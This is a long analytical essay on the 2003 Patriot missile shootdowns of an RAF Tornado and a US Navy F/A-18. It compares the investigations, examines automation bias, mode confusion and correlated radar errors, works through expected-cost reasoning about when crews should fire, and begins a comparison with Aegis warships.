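How long the crew could safely have waited depends on the Tornado's speed, which the Ministry did not publish. This estimate uses assumed speeds of 250 metres per second for the Tornado as it approached the battery and an average of 1 kilometre per second for the interceptor. If they met 16 miles (about 26 kilometres) out, the Tornado was about 32 kilometres away at launch and more than two minutes from the radar. If the crew had waited another minute to launch, the Tornado would have been 17 kilometres away and the interceptor would have met it at about 14 kilometres, so on these figures the crew could have waited that long and still defended itself.

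A target approaching at 1 kilometre per second would have given the crew much less time, reaching the radar from 32 kilometres away in 32 seconds. If the crew waited 20 seconds to fire, the interceptor would meet it only 6 kilometres out, with almost no time for a second shot if the first missed. Firing early makes sense against such a target, but the Army had trained the crew to fire early in general, with little practice in judging when it was safe to wait.

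### What the crew could have checked

The track's speed was therefore worth checking, because a target moving as slowly as a landing aircraft would have given the crew a reason for doubt and more time to act on it.

The Cove reports that the crew sent the track a second IFF query before firing. But a transponder with no power cannot reply to any query, so the second lack of a reply added almost no confirmation.

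The other Tornado, the lead aircraft, could have been a better clue, since The Cove reports that its IFF was working. The published accounts do not establish what the battery could see of it at that moment. If it was on the battery's display, the crew could have seen a friendly aircraft near the supposed missile, possibly on much the same path. The Cove argues that a crew that knew ZG710 was one of a pair, and was following the published procedures, would have been more likely to override the classification.

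The crew could also have asked whether the track was heading for Ali Al Salem, and whether any Iraqi aircraft was in a position to have launched a missile. To answer with confidence, it needed the flight routes and the battalion's wider air picture. The board thought that with this picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. McCarthy doubts the crew could have got the information by voice in time, because messages through the neighbouring battery took too long in both directions. He concludes that Mode 4 was, in effect, the battery's only means of identifying friendly aircraft. The crew could have judged speed and direction from its own display, but only if it suspected the classification was wrong.

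### Self-defence without negligence

US Central Command announced its own findings on 14 May 2004, the day the British summary appeared. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command's investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. They found no negligence, and no one faced charges or discipline. Colonel Tim Glaeser, who commanded the Patriot batteries defending Kuwait, had gone to Ali Al Salem in the days after the shootdown to apologise to the RAF.

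The British board also accepted that the crew had complied with the rules, so the two investigations do not contradict each other on that point. A finding of no negligence means that the crew met the standard expected of it, but much of the British board's criticism was of the standard itself. Hawley reports that the US Army's board of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns also had doubts about that standard, and considered Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training.

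The accounts differ more on what caused the misidentification. Central Command attributed it to the Tornado's failed transponder. The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. But the Patriot crew would also have had no reason to fire if the software had not classified the descending aircraft as a missile. Citing only the transponder makes the shootdown look like a British equipment failure and omits the American decisions that made an aircraft that sent no reply so vulnerable.

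At the inquest in October 2006, the coroner, Andrew Walker, called the deaths "entirely avoidable". He criticised the placing of an isolated battery so close to a busy flight path and, unlike the RAF board, described the crew as inadequately trained. His conclusion is compatible with Central Command's finding that the crew was not negligent, because others had far more time to prevent the deaths than the lieutenant at the console. Planners could have moved the route or the battery, the battalion could have sent the codes and narrower criteria, and the Army could have trained crews to recognise false alarms.

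## The F-16 incident and the US Navy F/A-18, March and April 2003

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado loss by Kuwaiti time, a US Air Force F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf. According to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, the battery's radar had locked on to the jet, and the pilot responded with an AGM-88, an American anti-radiation missile. It damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had feared an Iraqi missile of this type.

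The pilot probably thought the radar was Iraqi, which is how the Defense Science Board describes the incident. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon test director, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot "did the right thing". A lock did not necessarily mean a launch was coming, because Patriot's radar tracks many objects that its crew never engages. But a pilot with seconds to react had little chance of finding out whose radar it was or what its crew intended.

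If the pilot did mistake the battery for an Iraqi one, the shot is weak evidence of distrust in Patriot. Other pilots' accounts are better evidence. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, which found that many allied pilots considered Patriot a greater threat than any of Iraq's surface-to-air missiles. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, some released chaff (material that confuses radar), manoeuvred hard and called airborne controllers to get the battery to break its lock. One F-16 pilot was glad that nobody had been hurt on 24 March, but also that there was one fewer radar to target them. Such manoeuvres could have made identification harder, because an aircraft trying to escape may leave the route and height that mark it as friendly.

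Navy pilots were worried too. In his last e-mail, quoted by UPI (2003), Lieutenant Nathan White described the "airborne highways" that kept aircraft from colliding and kept them away from the Patriot batteries.

Sources count Patriot's mistakes differently because of the F-16 incident. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent. Hawley counts two in 11, leaving out the F-16 because the battery did not fire. Hawley's figure is the better measure of how often Patriot fired at the wrong target, although it omits the danger to Patriot crews from frightened or misinformed pilots.

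### Launchers on standby

Central Command called the F-16 incident "separate and distinct" from the Tornado loss but said it was considering procedural changes, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 war, later told the Los Angeles Times that the Army should have stood the system down until it knew why Patriot was shooting at friendly aircraft. That would have protected pilots but left troops without their main defence against ballistic missiles.

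Commanders compromised by keeping the launchers on standby. As Hawley describes it, batteries stayed in automatic mode, so the computer could still classify tracks and prepare engagements. Commanders would get a second look before anyone returned a launcher to ready, and the battery could still react quickly if the track was a real missile.

In semi-automatic mode, an operator would have approved a shot at a particular track. Under the standby arrangement, the person approved only a change in the launchers' status, and the computer then fired at any track that met its criteria. The arrangement therefore worked only if the second look was finished before anyone gave the order. If an officer gave the order early to save time while still checking the track, the computer could fire before the check was finished.

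### The night of 2 April

Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, travelled with a Patriot battalion before and during the invasion. His account in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) combines what he saw with what unnamed sources told him about the shootdown, which happened after he had left. He had already seen false missile tracks in Kuwait. Once, soldiers in the battalion's operations centre were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

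Commanders and soldiers said they had never seen such false tracks before coming to Kuwait. Raytheon's on-site trainer could not reproduce them for practice, so crews had to work out for themselves how to tell a false missile track from a real one. An Army review later found that a battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the invasion, but that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

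On 2 April, White and the pilot of a second F/A-18 were flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The shootdown came just after midnight in Iraq, which may be why Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003* puts it at 00:45 on 3 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the sequence of events from Central Command's summary of its investigation. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the target.

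The second battery was evidently the one Riggs calls Echo. His sources said its display showed a very convincing ballistic missile track, unlike any of the earlier false ones. The symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, and the computer had calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's position. Intelligence briefings had also predicted heavy missile strikes with chemical warheads in the Karbala Gap, a chokepoint on the way to Baghdad, and the 3rd Infantry Division was advancing near there.

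According to Central Command, the matching reports made operators at both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same missile and that it threatened American forces. The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley says the director wanted only to prepare for an engagement and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The track already met the computer's criteria, and only the launchers' standby status had prevented a shot. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired without further orders.

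Because the system was in automatic mode, the order removed the veto that commanders had added after the Tornado loss. To stop the launch after that, someone had to put a hold on the target or return the launchers to standby before the system fired. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have prepared the launchers to fire, as the director intended.

The override time, the review period that the 1987 manual describes, may not have helped either. If it applied to ballistic missiles in 2003 and ran while the launchers were on standby, it could have expired before the director gave the order.

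Echo's crew could have called up data showing whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Riggs's sources said the interceptors left before anyone could check. White saw two white flashes in his night-vision equipment, radioed that he had seen two launches, and tried to evade the missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes his father, who said Navy officials had told him that the missiles destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds. Echo's display showed that a ballistic missile had been destroyed, and the crew celebrated.

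### Two reports of one error

The two batteries' errors were probably not independent, so the second battery's report was not strong confirmation of the first's. Both used the same kind of radar and similar software to look at the same part of the sky, so an aircraft's flight path or a source of interference that misled one could easily mislead the other.

The effect on confidence can be large. After each report, the odds that a missile is real change as follows:

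new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the missile is real / chance of the report if it is not)

Suppose, for illustration, that one suspected missile in a hundred is real. A battery reports 95 per cent of the real ones and mistakenly reports 5 per cent of the others. One report raises the probability of a real missile from 1 to about 16 per cent, and a second, independent report raises it to about 78 per cent. But if the second battery repeats 90 per cent of the first battery's false reports, the second report raises the probability only to about 17 per cent, and a crew that treated the reports as independent would be far too confident.

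The second report had some value, because it made a fault confined to the first battery's radar less likely. The command centre's agreement added less, because its staff had no radar and were looking at tracks that the batteries had sent them. When they confirmed the missile to Echo, they were relying partly on Echo's own information. The computer calculates the launch and impact points from the track, so these were not separate evidence either, and a false track would produce false points however precise they looked on the display.

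Additional Patriot radars might even have contributed to the error. John Pike, a defence analyst whom Riggs interviewed, said that every radar was reporting a separate track, which could confuse the computer. Theodore Postol suspected that the radars were also interfering with one another. This would make the problem worse, since several batteries operating together could then share a false track.

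Independent confirmation had to come from a source other than the Patriot batteries. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, Aegis warships and airborne radar aircraft lacked the communication links and shared track data that people tended to assume existed. An airborne controller who knew where White's aircraft was could have given the command centre a reason to doubt both batteries. The Army's later fixes were partly meant to address this weakness. In December 2004, its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* listed satellite radio links between battalions and higher headquarters, and software that was better at classifying objects and matching tracks from different sources.

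### Where the accounts differ

Central Command, Hawley and Riggs's sources describe the same shootdown in different ways:

| Point | Central Command | Hawley | Riggs's sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the track was | White's aircraft, mistaken for a missile | A false track caused by interference | White's aircraft, displayed as a missile |
| The command centre's order | Put the targeted battery on "launch status" | Bring launchers to ready, as preparation | Bring launchers up to operate |
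| How the launch began | After the order | Automatically, once a launcher was ready | Through an automated sequence |

It is well established that a Patriot battery killed White, that Patriot operators believed there was an Iraqi missile when there was none, and that the launch followed an order from the command centre that changed the status of the launchers. Central Command and Riggs both describe more than one battery tracking the supposed missile and the command centre accepting it. Hawley's shorter account omits the second battery but does not conflict with theirs on this point.

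The director's intention is less certain. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which sounds like a deliberate decision to fire. Central Command's summary, as quoted by NBC News, is more ambiguous. According to Central Command, the command centre ordered the battery to launch status and two interceptors were then launched, which is compatible with Hawley's account. But it also wrote that the staff "had to quickly launch" an interceptor, which suggests that they wanted one in the air. Perhaps the director expected to fire, but not immediately on giving the order.

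Hawley is probably right that the order was not meant as permission to fire. He had discussed the findings with the senior officer who led the Army's inquiry. The board criticised the director for failing to terminate the engagement, which also fits Hawley's version. If the board had believed the director deliberately ordered the launch, it would more naturally have criticised that order. Central Command also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but it did not say which procedures or who had broken them.

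The origin of the track is harder to establish. Hawley says radar interference produced a false missile track. In his account, the PAC-3 interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached and found the F/A-18 instead of a missile. Central Command's simpler explanation is that the battery was tracking the F/A-18 itself and fired at it. Central Command did not explain how the system could mistake an aircraft for a much faster ballistic missile.

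Riggs's sources partly support a link between the tracks and real aircraft. They said that the other F/A-18 also changed from an unknown object to a ballistic missile on the display of another Patriot unit, Alpha Battery. The next day, Echo's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, which the sources believed were also friendly aircraft. If Postol was right, interference could have created the missile track, and the system could then have matched it to White's F/A-18, which would reconcile the accounts.

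But Riggs's account has weaknesses too. It says in one place that the Tornado's track was misclassified as a ballistic missile and in another as a cruise missile, whereas the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board say it was misclassified as an anti-radiation missile. His sources also said that none of the battalion's data recorders was working on 2 April, which would have made reconstruction difficult. The Defense Science Board acknowledged that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

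If the radar was tracking White's aircraft, the crew might have caught the mistake by checking its speed. If the track came from interference, the computer might have calculated a speed that looked right for a missile. Checking the track against a different type of sensor would have been useful in both cases.

### The abort and the reprimand

According to Hawley, an Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. The board thought there was enough evidence to terminate it after the interceptors had launched. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and thought the board's reasoning showed hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was.

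The times support him. If the interceptors reached White in less than ten seconds, any abort had to be completed in that time. Suppose the director took three seconds to notice an unexpected launch, three to decide it was a mistake and three to pass an order to Echo. That would have left less than one second for an operator at Echo to carry out the order and for the command to reach the interceptors. Echo's operators could have saved a few seconds by acting alone, but they believed a missile was about to hit them.

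If the order was only to prepare, the unexpected launch might have helped the director see that something had gone wrong, even without proof that the track was false. But the director also believed that a missile was approaching American troops, so an early launch could have looked like a fortunate mistake. Aborting it meant giving up the interceptors already in flight, with little or no time to replace them if the missile was real.

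The board may have been right that there was evidence that the track was not a missile. Riggs's sources said the radars clearly showed friendly aircraft in the area and the command centre could see a second, unidentified object. Those facts were a good reason to investigate before making the launchers ready, but they were much less useful to a director who had to interpret them while the interceptors were in flight.

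Events at Alpha Battery that night suggest that a veto before launch was more realistic. Alpha was about 100 miles south of Echo, so it had more time when the other F/A-18 appeared as a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources said that Alpha received orders to launch, but that its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. If this is correct, Alpha cannot have been in the same condition as Echo, because a system in automatic mode with ready launchers would have engaged a track that met its criteria while the officers waited. Either Alpha's launchers were still on standby or its crew had kept control of the decision to fire.

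Alpha's officers also took a risk, because their delay could have led to deaths if the missile had been real. Echo's crew faced a harder choice, because the predicted impact point was its own position and it had less time. By the next day, Echo's officers knew more about the system's mistakes. When the 15 missile tracks appeared, Echo had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire on its own, but its officers did not trust the tracks and held fire.

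Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley reports only that the board recommended a reprimand, so both accounts could be correct. General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the investigation's findings, and the reviewers may have rejected the recommendation. In the US Army, a reprimand from a general can also be an administrative measure, so officials might not have counted it as discipline. Neither Hawley nor Central Command says whether the director was reprimanded.

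White's father, Dennis White, who had flown in Vietnam, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers personally responsible. He had earlier told Riggs that he feared low-ranking soldiers would become scapegoats for technical problems. He was angrier that nobody had warned pilots that Patriot was displaying friendly aircraft as missiles.

Ding argues that military boards of inquiry tend to avoid questions about system design because the officers on them do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. In Patriot's case, Ding places much of the responsibility on a development process that did not seek operators' feedback until the design was nearly complete. The Army's board did look beyond the director, criticising Patriot training for emphasising rote drills over critical thinking. But a reprimand for failing to abort would have punished an officer for missing the last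 and shortest chance to save White. Commanders had created a larger problem days earlier, when they relied solely on withholding the order to prepare the launchers to keep an automatic system from firing.

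## Why the Patriot crews did not stop the shots

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked in a message about the two shootdowns, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He described a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A director forwarded the message to Hawley at the Army Research Laboratory. Hawley was not surprised by the shootdowns, which he thought had been likely ever since the Army switched Patriot to automatic mode and assumed that nothing else had to change.

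The laboratory's work for Vane became known as the Patriot Vigilance project, but his complaint covered more than vigilance. He also saw a "lack of cognizance" of what the displays showed, and an "absolute trust in automation". Such trust is a different fault from inattention, because a trusting operator can notice a symbol that an inattentive one would miss and still fire.

### What the project concluded

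For their case study, Hawley's team spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train and operate. Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had got into a position where such incidents were, in Hawley's words, "almost inevitable", rather than have the two engagements reconstructed again.

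The team's causal model starts with what it called undisciplined automation. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the crews, without establishing whether people could do it. For Patriot, that included catching the software's classification errors. Army tests had revealed such errors, but the crews' training and procedures did not cover them. Patriot's apparent success in 1991 encouraged a culture of firing early and trusting the system. Training consisted largely of drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key battery and battalion positions. The team concluded that all this had made crews prone to automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without the checks the situation calls for.

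Jens Rasmussen's distinction between rule-based and knowledge-based work, which Hawley and colleagues use, helps explain why drills prepared the crews poorly. In rule-based work, a person recognises a situation and applies a learned rule, such as firing when the display shows an anti-radiation missile and there is no reply to the IFF query. In knowledge-based work, no rule fits, so the person has to reason from an understanding of the system and the battle, as an officer does when noticing that a "missile" is moving at the speed of a landing aircraft. Drills mostly improve rule-based work. Hawley borrows the word "experiosclerosis" to describe crews who believe they are ready for combat because they are good at the routines.

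The model is plausible, but the team built it after the shootdowns and had no comparison group. Crews with much the same training carried out nine successful engagements, and if the reporter Robert Riggs's sources are right, Alpha Battery held fire on the second F/A-18. The model therefore does more to explain why mistakes were likely than why these particular crews made them.

Ding instead attributes Patriot's malfunction to the distance between the Army's users and its software contractors, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. That may well be true of the misclassification itself, but Alpha's officers apparently faced the same kind of error and did not fire, so a malfunction did not have to end in a shootdown. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* is closer to Hawley and treats Patriot as a case of bias rooted in an organisation's policies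 and procedures.

### Lapsed vigilance

People get worse at detecting rare signals during a long watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Hawley and colleagues cite research published in 1982 by Davies and Parasuraman indicating that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

Laboratory findings about quiet displays apply only partly to the work of Patriot crews. The crews had long waits for a target, as the United States had up to 40 fire units in the war and together they carried out 11 engagements in a month. But their screens were not empty. The coalition flew 41,000 flights in 30 days, so an aircraft took off somewhere in the theatre almost every minute. The software also marked anything it classified as a missile with its own symbol, so operators did not have to pick out a faint signal themselves.

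The vigilance decrement would be expected to make a crew miss a real missile, but the 2003 crews noticed and acted on missiles that did not exist. The Ministry of Defence reports that the Tornado track was interrogated for IFF before the launch, so somebody had seen it and followed at least part of the procedure. It was 02:48 in Kuwait and the crew may have been tired, but there is little evidence that their attention lapsed. On 2 April, two batteries and the command centre all picked up the supposed missile within a short time of one another.

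The first crew may have made an earlier mistake by not following the Tornado before its descent. If it had been following the plane, it would have known that the "missile" had been flying like an aircraft for some time. If it was not, Patriot officers' lack of practice at following other traffic seems a more likely reason than fatigue.

Vane's "one minute of panic" fits the evidence better than his 23 hours of boredom. Hawley takes the phrase to mean a crew's scramble to get back into the loop and work out what is happening. People who have been supervising a machine are slower to take over from it, partly because they have to make sense of an unfamiliar situation from scratch. They may also carry out checks without thinking. Hawley and colleagues note that designers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, and that operators can fill it in without considering what the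 entries mean. A crew could make an IFF query in the same way. The query in the Tornado case shows that the Patriot crew was awake, but not whether anyone considered how much a missing reply proved.

### Misplaced trust

Hawley and colleagues also cite Mosier and Skitka (1996), who noted that people who rely on automated decisions can become less attentive to information that contradicts the machine. For a Patriot crew, such information might be a track's low speed, a friendly aircraft close beside it or a route leading to an allied runway.

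There is good evidence that the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system. It is harder to show that the crew in the Tornado case ignored contradictory evidence, because it had so little evidence of any kind. A more sceptical crew with the same console and broken communications could still have spent half of its available minute watching the track. The RAF board thought that a delay would probably have led the system to reclassify the aircraft. If the board was right, less trust could have saved the Tornado without any new equipment.

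Why the crew did not stop the shot at the F/A-18 depends on which account of the launch is correct. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation. In the CNA's account, Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". This sounds as if the battery was in semi-automatic mode. In Hawley's account, the battery fired automatically after an order that the tactical director meant only as preparation.

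The CNA report deserves to be taken seriously because Larry Lewis, who wrote it, briefed the Defense Science Board several times for its review of Patriot in 2003 and 2004. But Hawley's account better explains why an order about launcher status led to a shot. The two accounts might be compatible if the "approval" was the director's acceptance of the track and the order that followed. If the CNA's wording is literally correct, automation bias explains most of what happened. If Hawley is right, automation bias explains why the staff believed the missile was real, but nobody approved the shot itself.

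"Absolute trust" overstates these crews' confidence in the system. In a press report republished by the AI Incident Database, Riggs describes operators asking themselves whether a target was real or "a figment of a computer's imagination". Soldiers in Kuwait had seen false missiles before the invasion, and Echo Battery's operators thought the track on 2 April looked more convincing than the earlier false ones. Their experience may have worked against them, because if they had learned to recognise errors by their appearance, a false track that looked right would have been harder to doubt. Echo's officers held fire on 15 supposed missiles the next day, so they quickly became less trusting after bad news.

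### Missing information

The RAF board counted the isolation of the battery that shot down the Tornado among the causes. Isolation explains why the crew did not stop the shot at least as well as trust in the display does. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and this one had even less contact than most. Better information might have prevented the shootdown without any change in the crew's training, because soldiers who trust a display will presumably also trust it when it labels an aircraft friendly.

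On 2 April the crews had many reports, but all came from the same kind of sensor. Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* describes how two similar radars in the same operating mode could track one target and generate a false ballistic missile, or "ghost", though he presents this explanation as a guess.

Both crews also lacked information about Patriot itself. Supervising a machine well requires some idea of when it goes wrong, but the Army had not included the known classification errors in its training. Some of the crews' apparent bias may therefore have been a reasonable conclusion from bad instruction. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley argues that a crew can control the system effectively only if it can get an adequate picture of the situation and has the expertise to understand it. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked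 an adequate picture, while Echo and its command centre had a fuller one but were poorly prepared to recognise that several reports could share an error.

### Confusion about the mode

Only the F/A-18 engagement shows evidence of confusion about the system's mode. In the Tornado case, the lieutenant reportedly pressed the launch button, and there is no sign that anyone at that battery expected a different result.

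If Hawley is right about the director's mistake on 2 April, the mistake explains how the belief that the target was a missile led to a launch, but not why people held that belief. In semi-automatic mode, Echo's crew would still have had to decide whether to fire, and might have had time to call up the target's speed. White might still have died, because the staff were increasingly sure the target was a missile and the director could have ordered a deliberate shot a few seconds later.

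Mode confusion is easier to prevent than misplaced trust. A commander can make the mode prominent on every display or require an operator to repeat it before changing the launchers' status. No such simple measure will give an inexperienced officer good judgement about radar tracks.

### Why agreeing with the machine usually worked

Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements were mistakes, so a crew that always agreed with the system would have been right nine times out of 11, or 82 per cent of the time.

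In the sky, however, there were about 4,600 friendly flights for each missile (41,000 flights divided by nine missiles), which the Defense Science Board rounded to 4,000 to one. The true ratio was higher, because *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), the U.S. Air Force's statistical summary of the air campaign, counts 41,404 flights but leaves out special forces and Army helicopters.

With so few missiles among so many friendly flights, the software had to be extremely accurate to be useful. If it had recognised all nine missiles but mislabelled one friendly flight in 1,000, it would have labelled 41 friendly flights as missiles, and fewer than one in five of its missile labels would have been correct. For a missile label to be right more often than wrong, the software had to mislabel fewer than one friendly flight in about 4,600. Patriot actually shot down about one in 20,000. With up to 62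 coalition fire units in the region, the board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault would eventually have led to a shootdown.

The figure of 82 per cent probably overstates the system's accuracy, because it counts only the occasions when a battery fired. Riggs's sources described 16 more false missiles on which crews held fire: Alpha's F/A-18 and the 15 tracks at Echo the next day. Including them, only nine of 27 supposed missiles, or one in three, were real. This is a rough figure from unnamed sources, and the 15 tracks appeared together and may have had a single cause. But it suggests that crews were already filtering out many of the system's mistakes, and that a crew that always agreed with the system could have done much worse.

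Few soldiers could have learned any of this from their own engagements. There were only 11 engagements, so at least 29 of the 40 American fire units never fired. A crew with five engagements, each with an 18 per cent chance of error, would still have had a 37 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes. It might also make a mistake without recognising it, as Echo's crew did when it celebrated. Hawley argues that crews should build trust gradually from experience. They get too little experience in combat for that, so most of it has to come from training that includes the system's errors.

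### Did Iraq fire any anti-radiation missiles?

The overall success rate also hides a large difference between the two labels that led to the shootdowns. Patriot was right nine times out of ten when it engaged a supposed ballistic missile, but the only supposed anti-radiation missile it engaged was actually the Tornado.

Iraq almost certainly fired no anti-radiation missiles. The Times reported that Iraq used none against coalition ground systems, and other records agree. Aircraft normally carry these weapons, and *What Happened to the Iraqi Air Force?* (2015), by the US Air Force historian Haulman, found that Iraq's air force did not fly a single sortie against the invasion. Elliott's *Roche, Jumper give Senate war update* reports that the US Air Force's civilian head told senators on 26 March, four days after the Tornado loss, that Iraq's air force had not flown. The list of Iraqi munitions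 that Central Command gave to Boese in April included no anti-radiation missiles. There is no evidence of a launch from the ground or from a drone, though one is conceivable.

The coalition fired 408 AGM-88 anti-radiation missiles, according to the U.S. Air Force. An F-16 pilot fired one of them south of Najaf, and it hit a Patriot radar. Patriot batteries did not fire at that missile, the only real anti-radiation missile known to have hit them, but they did engage an aircraft that the software had labelled as one.

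The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not know how the war would turn out. It was still the first days of the campaign, and the Air Force estimated that Iraq had started with about 325 combat aircraft. But planners could have made a rough forecast. Suppose they expected 41,000 friendly flights in the month and one Iraqi anti-radiation missile fired at a Patriot battery. If the software mislabelled one friendly flight in 41,000 as such a missile, a battery seeing the missile symbol would have had an even chance of facing a real one. If it mislabelled one in 4,100, there would be ten false missiles for each real one, and the chance that the missile was real would fall to 9 per cent. A missing IFF reply would not raise that chance much, because the software had already taken it into account.

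### How sure should a crew be before it fires?

Whether a 9 per cent chance justifies a shot depends on what each mistake would cost. The earlier comparison of 1,000 deaths with 10 was one case of a general rule. Let P be the probability that the target is hostile. F is the cost of hitting a friend, and L is the cost of letting a missile through that the shot would have stopped. If the crew fires, its expected loss is (1 − P) × F. If it holds fire, its expected loss is P × L. It should therefore fire if

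P × L > (1 − P) × F

which rearranges to

P > F / (F + L)

The table measures both costs in deaths. The values of F are the crews of the two aircraft, while those of L are illustrative.

| Supposed target | F | L | Fire if P is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile that mainly damages the radar | 2 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Anti-radiation missile whose hit also leaves troops undefended | 2 | 6 | 25% |
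| Ballistic missile aimed at a battery | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Ballistic missile with a chemical warhead aimed at troops | 1 | 100 | 1% |

The F-16 incident gives some support to the low value of L in the first row, since the missile damaged the radar but, as Bertuccelli notes, injured nobody. However, this was a single hit, and the Patriot crew's shelter stands close to the radar. The second row has a higher L because losing a radar also exposes the people whom the battery protects. At a 9 per cent chance of a real missile, a crew should still hold fire in both rows, because a hit would have to lead to more than 20 deaths on average to justify the shot.

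It is much harder to argue that crews should use their veto more often when the apparent threat is a ballistic missile. In the earlier illustration of the F/A-18 engagement, the chance of a real missile was about 17 per cent after two reports that largely shared the same errors. That is well below even odds, but above both thresholds in the table for a ballistic missile. On those figures, a director who had correctly discounted the second report should still have fired if there was no time to find out more. Waiting to be at least 50 per cent sure would lead to more deaths. If there is a 30 per cent chance of a missile that would kill 100 people, holding fire results in 30 deaths on average, and firing results in less than one.

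The calculation changes if the crew can make a quick check. For the battery in the third row, P is 17 per cent. If checking the target's speed would reveal a friendly aircraft nine times out of ten, the check would save 0.83 × 0.9 × 1, or about 0.75 lives on average. It would also lose an average of 0.17 × 20 × d lives, where d is the added chance that a real missile gets through because the crew waited or misread the speed. The check is worth making if d is below about 22 per cent, or below about 4 per cent if 100 lives are at risk instead of 20.

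A delay of a few seconds could easily meet the first of those limits but might not meet the second. According to the Arms Control Association, batteries had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage Iraq's short-range FROG-7 missiles, so a 15-second check would take up a sixth of the time. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had a slower target and could have waited at much less risk. A veto is most valuable when the check is quick, reliable and independent of whatever caused the error. If interference had given the F/A-18 track a missile's speed, even a careful look at the display would not have revealed the mistake.

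The same reasoning applies to the war as a whole. A policy that stopped both mistaken shots would have saved three lives. If it had also let through one of the nine ballistic missiles, and that missile had killed four or more people, the policy would have led to more deaths than it prevented. A stricter rule for anti-radiation missiles alone would have saved the Tornado's crew without letting any Iraqi missile through, given what Iraq fired.

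Deaths are an incomplete measure of F. A mistaken shot also frightens friendly pilots and may lead commanders to restrict the batteries, which then protect fewer people. Hawley reports that after White's death the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often left too little time to get that permission. The restriction led to no deaths in that campaign because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage.

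## How Aegis warships use and limit automatic fire

A commander who can require stronger evidence before firing on one kind of target does not have to restrict every shot. Patriot batteries had little ability to set such requirements in 2003. Crews of US Navy warships with the Aegis combat system have much more, because they write many of the conditions for firing themselves.

According to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), the Pentagon considered in the late 1960s whether the Army and the Navy could develop one air defence system together, and concluded that a fully common system was impractical. Montgomery, a Navy commander, finds the resulting systems, Patriot and Aegis, extraordinarily similar but thinks the two services trained people to use them in very different ways. Aegis entered service in 1983 and was on more than 80 US warships when Scharre, a former infantry soldier,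 published *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons.

*Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (2020), published by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, divides a ship's combat system into parts that detect, control and engage. In Aegis, a fixed radar called SPY does most of the detecting. It can follow more than 100 targets while searching and guiding missiles. A computer called Command and Decision identifies tracks and compares them with the crew's rules, and a weapons control computer carries out the engagement.

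### Who decides on a ship

The crew fights from the combat information centre, a room deep inside the ship. Ziezulewicz (2025), in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, reports that 10 to 20 sailors are on watch there, led by a tactical action officer. Some track aircraft and missiles, while others watch for boats, submarines and electronic signals. Someone is usually talking to the aircraft, and many sailors listen to a different audio circuit in each ear.

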